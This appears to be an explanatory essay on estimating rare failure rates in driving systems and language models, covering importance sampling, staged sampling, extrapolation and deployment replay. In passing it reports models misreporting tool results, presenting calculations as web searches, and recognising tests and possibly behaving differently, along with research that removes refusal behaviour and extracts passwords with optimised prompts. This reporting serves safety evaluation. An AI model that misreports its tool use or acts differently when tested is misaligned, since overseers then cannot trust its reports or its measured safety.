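Let p(x) be the probability of case x in normal use, and let h(x) be 1 if the system fails on it and 0 otherwise. The failure rate μ is the sum of p(x)h(x) over all cases. A developer can draw test cases from a different distribution, q(x), in which failures are common. Multiplying and dividing each term by q(x) leaves the sum unchanged:

μ = Σ p(x)h(x) = Σ q(x) × [p(x)/q(x)] × h(x).

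The last expression is an average over test cases, so a test with N cases gives the estimate

(1/N) Σ w(xᵢ)h(xᵢ), where w(x) = p(x)/q(x).

This method is called importance sampling. The weight w makes a failure count for less if it occurs more often in the test than in use. The estimate is correct on average if q(x) is above zero for every case on which the system could fail in use.

Suppose flooded roads make up 1 in 100,000 cases in use, and the operator's system fails on one in ten of them and nowhere else. Its true failure rate is then 1 in a million. If half the cases in a simulator are flooded roads, each simulated flood has a weight of 0.00001/0.5, or 0.00002. A test of 1,000 simulated cases should produce about 500 floods and 50 failures, which gives an estimate of 50 × 0.00002/1,000, or 1 in a million. The standard error is about 14% of the rate. Direct sampling would need 53 million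 cases, or 144 years of operation, for the same precision.

### When the test leaves out a kind of failure

Now suppose the system also fails whenever a power line has fallen across the road, which happens once in 200,000 cases. The true failure rate is then 6 in a million. If the simulator has no fallen power lines, the estimate stays at 1 in a million. Simulating more cases narrows the confidence interval around that estimate but doesn't bring it closer to the true rate.

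Including fallen lines in the simulation barely helps if they are very rare there. If they make up one simulated case in a million, the estimate is correct on average, because each such failure has a weight of 5. But 999 out of 1,000 tests of this size will contain no fallen line and again give about 1 in a million, with an apparent standard error of 14%. The remaining test will give about 5,000 in a million. The true standard error is about 26 times the failure rate, which almost no test would reveal.

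Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, split the error into two parts. If a share r of the test cases fail, the variance of the estimate, relative to the square of the true rate, is

(1 − r + D) / (Nr),

where D measures how unevenly the test amplifies different failures. With floods alone, r is 0.05 and D is zero. Adding the fallen lines raises D to about 35,000. A developer can't rely on the test to reveal this, because the largest contributions to D come from the failures that the test hardly ever produces. Yang and colleagues therefore warn that the observed weights cannot certify that a test covers the failures it has not produced.

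### Driving simulators

Engineers used these methods on driverless cars before language models became widespread. In 2018, Matthew O'Kelly and colleagues published a method for testing a complete driving system with rare-event simulation. An overview of similar work on AI agents appeared in 2025.

Accelerated simulation can quickly measure how often software fails in a simulated flood, but it can't replace evidence from roads. Estimating the real failure rate requires weighting each simulated situation by how often it occurs in real traffic, and even a decade of records would give only a rough frequency for floods. The simulated water, sensors and other drivers must also behave like real ones. Waymo cites its simulations of fatal crashes alongside its road record, which seems the right way to use them.

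### Making a language model less safe on purpose

One of these problems does not arise with language models. The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so a developer with access to the model can compute the importance weights exactly for any prompt.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested the model Llama-3.1-8B on 313 harmful requests. When the model always chose the most probable next token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When it answered each request 10,000 times with normal randomness, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

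To measure rates of harmful responses with fewer samples, researchers made an unsafe version of each model. They took the average difference between the model's internal activations on unsafe and safe examples, and added it to the activations as the model wrote. They could also blend the unsafe version with the original at every token, so that every response the original could give remained possible. Importance sampling from these versions matched direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer responses, and could estimate rates near 1 in 10,000 from 500 responses. But the comparison is weak at such low rates, because the 10,000 direct responses used to check the estimate would contain only about one harmful response.

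A precise estimate for one prompt is also a poor guide to the rate for similar prompts. Angell and colleagues had another model reword the requests without trying to defeat the safety training. The most harmful of 25 rewordings of one request raised the estimated failure rate from about 1 in 7 million to 1 in 700.

Yang and colleagues instead train an unsafe version of the model, adjusting its parameters to make the failure more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the original. For events with probabilities between 1 in 10 million and 1 in a billion, this method was on average over 800 times as efficient as direct sampling, with training included. With 128 samples per estimate, 95% of the estimates for these events were typically within a factor of 16 of the true rate.

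That is a large advance, but the models were small, and the events were appearances of particular tokens, which a program can check exactly. A developer who wants to know how often an agent deletes important data needs a training signal that covers every way it might do so. If the signal misses one, the penalty can't correct for the omission.

### Sampling in stages

A developer can also break a rare failure into a series of more common steps. Suppose one simulated drive in ten comes within some distance of a crash, one in ten of those comes closer, and so on for six stages, the last of which is the crash itself. The crash rate is then 0.1⁶, or 1 in a million. At each stage, the program discards the drives that did not get close enough, copies the rest, and varies the copies before continuing. With 1,000 drives at each stage, or 6,000 in total, the standard error would ideally be about 23%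 of the crash rate. Direct sampling would need about 18.5 million drives to be as precise.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, applied this staged method to the internal activations of very small language models. They estimated how often random input would make a particular token the model's top prediction, for tokens with true rates between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Importance sampling over input text often found no examples of the rarest events, so it gave an estimate of zero. The staged method was less biased than its strongest competitor, which tended to overestimate. Which of the two scored better depended on how heavily underestimates were penalized. A developer worried about missing a dangerous failure may reasonably prefer the method that tends to overestimate.

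Weighted ensemble sampling works in stages without changing the model. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026), the model writes many responses at once, and the program regularly pauses to sort the unfinished ones into groups. It copies responses from small, promising groups and keeps fewer from the large ones. Each group's total weight stays the same, so the estimate is correct on average however the program forms the groups.

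Whether the method is worth using still depends on how the groups are chosen. For one prompt, a small story-writing model produced a toxic story about once in 80,000 attempts. The best grouping was 2.16 times as efficient as direct sampling, while grouping by how toxic the story was so far was only 0.38 times as efficient, and random grouping 0.18 times. The reference rate is based on about 13 toxic stories in a million, so small differences in accuracy between the methods mean little.

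The same work includes an example of a missed kind of failure. The researchers lowered the toxicity score that counted as a failure and reused the samples they already had. Two importance-sampling methods, which had concentrated on the most toxic stories, underestimated the failure rate by about 60% under the broadest definition of failure. The weighted ensemble's best estimates stayed within about 2% of the reference.

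*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) combines samples from several distributions, each biased to a different degree, to cover the range from typical to extreme outputs. The paper uses this method to study how often a model trained on children's stories writes text that is very hard to read. When Yang and colleagues tried the method on events rarer than about 1 in 100,000, they found none, partly because the method explores by making local changes to existing text and can miss isolated ways to fail.

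### Extrapolating from the worst cases

Importance sampling and staged sampling have to produce failures, which may be too expensive or dangerous outside a simulator. Extrapolation needs only a measure of how close each test case came to failing.

Jones and colleagues, whose work on rare behaviour in language models appeared at the start, use the probability that a particular query produces the unwanted behaviour. A query that has never produced a harmful answer may still have a probability of 1 in 10,000 of doing so. For each query with probability p, they calculate a score

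ψ = −ln(−ln p),

which rises as p rises. They then take the ten highest scores in the test and fit a straight line to

ln S = aψ + b,

where S is the share of queries with a score above ψ. The line gives the score that one query in n should exceed, −(ln n + b)/a, even if n is much larger than the test. Converting the score back to a probability gives a forecast for the worst of n queries. Extreme value theory, which studies the largest values in big samples, gives a reason to expect the straight line for many distributions, but does not guarantee it.

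Suppose the worst 1% of queries have a probability of at least 10⁻⁸, and the worst 0.1% at least 10⁻⁶. On the straight line, every tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies the exponent by the same factor, here 6/8.

| Queries | Probability for the worst query | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 million | Test |
| 1,000 | 1 in a million | Test |
| 10,000 | 1 in 32,000 | Forecast |
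| 100,000 | 1 in 2,400 | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 340 | Forecast |

Small errors in the test become much larger in the forecast. If the figure for 1,000 queries had been 1 in 10 million, the forecast for a million would have been about 1 in 49,000. Fitting the line to ten scores instead of two makes it steadier, but the forecast still depends on very few queries.

Jones and colleagues forecast the chance of at least one harmful answer in the whole deployment by combining each query's probability of producing one. If these probabilities are p₁, p₂ and so on, and each query receives one answer, the chance is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)… This can be high even if no single query is very likely to produce a harmful answer.

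They tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual probability 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 queries to forecast 90,000. It was too low 34% of the time. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts were off by much more than a factor of ten. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ten, had an average error of about 250 and was too low 72% of the time.

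Most of these experiments measured the probability of one fixed harmful answer, which takes little computation but leaves out other harmful answers. A smaller experiment that sampled complete answers also gave accurate forecasts. None of the experiments tested what happens when users start asking different kinds of questions, and no forecast went beyond about a thousand times the size of the test.

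Pernice and Aranguri extrapolate across versions of a model instead of across queries. They blend the model Qwen 3 4B with a version whose tendency to refuse has been removed, and measure how often each blend complies with a harmful request. If compliance falls from 10% to 1% to 0.1% as the share of the original model rises from 60% to 70% to 80%, a straight line through the logarithms of these rates predicts 0.001% for the original. The method needed up to 30 times fewer responses than direct sampling to identify which prompts would eventually produce a harmful answer. This shows that it can rank prompts by risk, which is easier than estimating their compliance rates accurately. The straight line is only an observed pattern, and they warn that it may not hold elsewhere.

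### The group that the test missed

In *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) found that chance variation in the highest scores makes forecasts like those of Jones and colleagues too high on average for almost any practical size of test. One reason is that random scatter in the scores flattens the fitted line, and a flatter line reaches a higher score before it falls to one query in n. The shape of the true distribution can add to this error or partly offset it. A developer would usually prefer a forecast that is too high to one that is too low, because it leads to unnecessary caution instead of false confidence.

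The forecast can be far too low if the test misses a small group of cases with a high failure rate. Schwarzer and Niekum built an example from small grid puzzles in which a program must reach a goal without entering traps. About 0.15% of the puzzles are full of traps, and the rest have none. On average, the test contains 0.15 puzzles with traps and the deployment contains three, so there is an 86% chance that the test has none and a 95% chance that the deployment has at least one. If the test has none, the forecast is based on a line through the ten worst trap-free puzzles and doesn't account for traps.

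They also created this problem with a language model that had to keep a password secret. For one password, the forecast implied a 35% chance that the worst prompt would extract it. The actual chance was 93%, because a rare group of specially optimised prompts was far more effective than the rest.

Flooded roads would cause the same error. A test of 1,000 ordinary cases has a 99% chance of containing no flooded roads, and its ten worst results might all come from heavy traffic on dry roads. A developer who knows about floods can test them separately and weight the results by how often floods occur. For groups that nobody has thought of, the Good-Turing estimate of the missing mass, which is the total probability of groups absent from the sample, gives some warning.

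Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model so that forecasts of its worst failures become more accurate. Their method ignores changes that would improve the forecasts by making a case riskier. In the password game, it reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 on passwords not used in training and greatly lowered the risk of a leak. But the rare prompts in the final test were of the same general kind as those in training, so the experiment does not show that a model trained this way would be predictable on an entirely new kind of failure.

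### Replaying real use

Replaying what users did lets a developer find some groups of cases without thinking of them first. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI did this for its GPT-5 series. A program picks a random point in a conversation with an earlier model, deletes everything after the user's message, and has the new model write the next reply. Another model checks the reply for unwanted behaviour. The share of replies that show such behaviour is the forecast of how often the new model will produce it after release.

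The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases and tracked 20 kinds of behaviour, including hateful content, invented facts and false accounts of what a tool had returned. For GPT-5.4, the researchers froze their forecasts after the release but before they looked at the outcomes. The next table compares four of the forecasts with the rates for the previous model, GPT-5.2, all per 100,000 replies.

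| Behaviour | Forecast | Previous model | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misreporting tool results | 198 | 65 | 207 |
| Hateful content | 25 | 18 | 39 |
| Invented facts | 127 | 268 | 322 |
| Presenting a calculation as a web search | 1.7 | 11 | 35.2 |

The method was good at predicting the direction of large changes. Over three releases, the rate of some kind of prohibited content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The replay correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of them. OpenAI's usual tests, which use prompts that had caused trouble before, did so in seven.

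The replay's forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same (p = 0.66). They were better for 11 of the 20 behaviours and worse for nine. The replay did better on eight of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but a developer does not know in advance which rates will change. Williams and colleagues also report that, after seeing the outcomes, they found and corrected an error in one of the previous rates. The error had made their method look better.

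The worst forecast was for a behaviour in which the model uses its web browser to do a calculation but acts as though it has searched for information. The forecast was 1.7 per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. To find the cause, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. Because the model and the conversations were the same, the errors that remained had to come from differences between the simulation and the real service. These differences explained most of the largest errors. Without them, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of only about 2.5.

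Such differences matter even more for agents, whose actions depend on files, websites and other software. The researchers had a language model imitate the tools, and gave it the original conversation, a copy of the code, examples of past tool results and read-only access to network services. They then showed a second model one real and one simulated session and asked it which was real. It chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to guessing. When the first model lacked the extra information, the second chose the simulated session only 11.6% of the time.

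Replay also makes it harder for a model to recognise that it is being tested, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently. When GPT-5.2 judged records of its own work, it labelled at least 98.9% of the records from each conventional test as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. It labelled replayed conversations as tests at a rate close to that for real ones.

### How rare a failure can replay find?

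Williams and colleagues also looked for new kinds of misbehaviour in about 700,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4, and found none. They assumed that their audit would detect any kind that occurred at least ten times. Allowing for up to ten new kinds and a 5% chance of missing any of them leaves a 0.5% chance of missing each one. To be missed that rarely, a behaviour must occur 20 times on average in 700,000 conversations, a rate of 0.00286%. The rule of three would give a limit about seven times lower, but only for an audit that never misses an example.

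Even 0.00286% is a high rate for a popular service. ChatGPT reportedly receives more than 2.5 billion messages a day, so a behaviour at that rate could occur about 70,000 times a day. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. A replay of a million conversations would have only about a 10% chance of including it. They suggest replaying more of the conversations most likely to cause trouble, then correcting for the oversampling, which would be importance sampling again.

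A larger replay would not solve every problem. If a new model can do things its predecessor could not, old conversations may never prompt it to do them. The audit also relies on the model's written reasoning to detect some kinds of deception, and future models' written reasoning may reveal less.

### What near misses can add

A near miss is a case that came close to failure, such as a car stopping just short of a flood. If near misses are counted to include failures, the failure rate is the rate of near misses multiplied by the chance that one ends in failure. Suppose near misses occur once in 1,000 cases and one in 1,000 of them ends in failure. An operator handling 1,000 cases a day would record about 365 near misses a year, enough to estimate their rate to within about 10%, but would wait nearly three years on average for one failure.

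Near misses therefore make it much quicker to compare two versions of the software. Detecting that a new version has halved the rate of near misses would take about 37 days with each version, while detecting the same change in failures would take a century with each. To conclude that failures have also halved, the operator has to assume that near misses are as likely to end in failure as before. An update that makes the car brake later, for example, might halve the number of near misses but make each one four times as likely to end in a crash, which would double the crash rate.

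The operator could replay each of the 365 near misses 100 times in a simulator, with small changes in speed, timing and road surface. If one replay in 1,000 ended in failure, there would be about 36 failures. That would be enough to estimate the chance of a near miss becoming a failure to within about a third, if the replays were independent and the simulator realistic.

How close a case seems to failure can be a poor guide to whether it will fail. Some failures have no near miss to record. A car that does not recognise a flooded road drives straight in without braking. Counts of hard braking would miss this, and would mostly reflect common dangers such as sudden stops in traffic. Similarly, in the story-writing experiment, sorting unfinished stories by how toxic they already were worked worse than not sorting them at all.

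Near misses are most useful when the usual statistics record no harm. For example, Waymo's 11 closed-lane incidents in the autumn of 2026 caused no injuries. Even if the incidents were independent, that record would be compatible with a chance of injury as high as 24% per incident. Several happened on the same day, which weakens the evidence further. But an operator can justify keeping the cars away from closed lanes without knowing the chance of injury.
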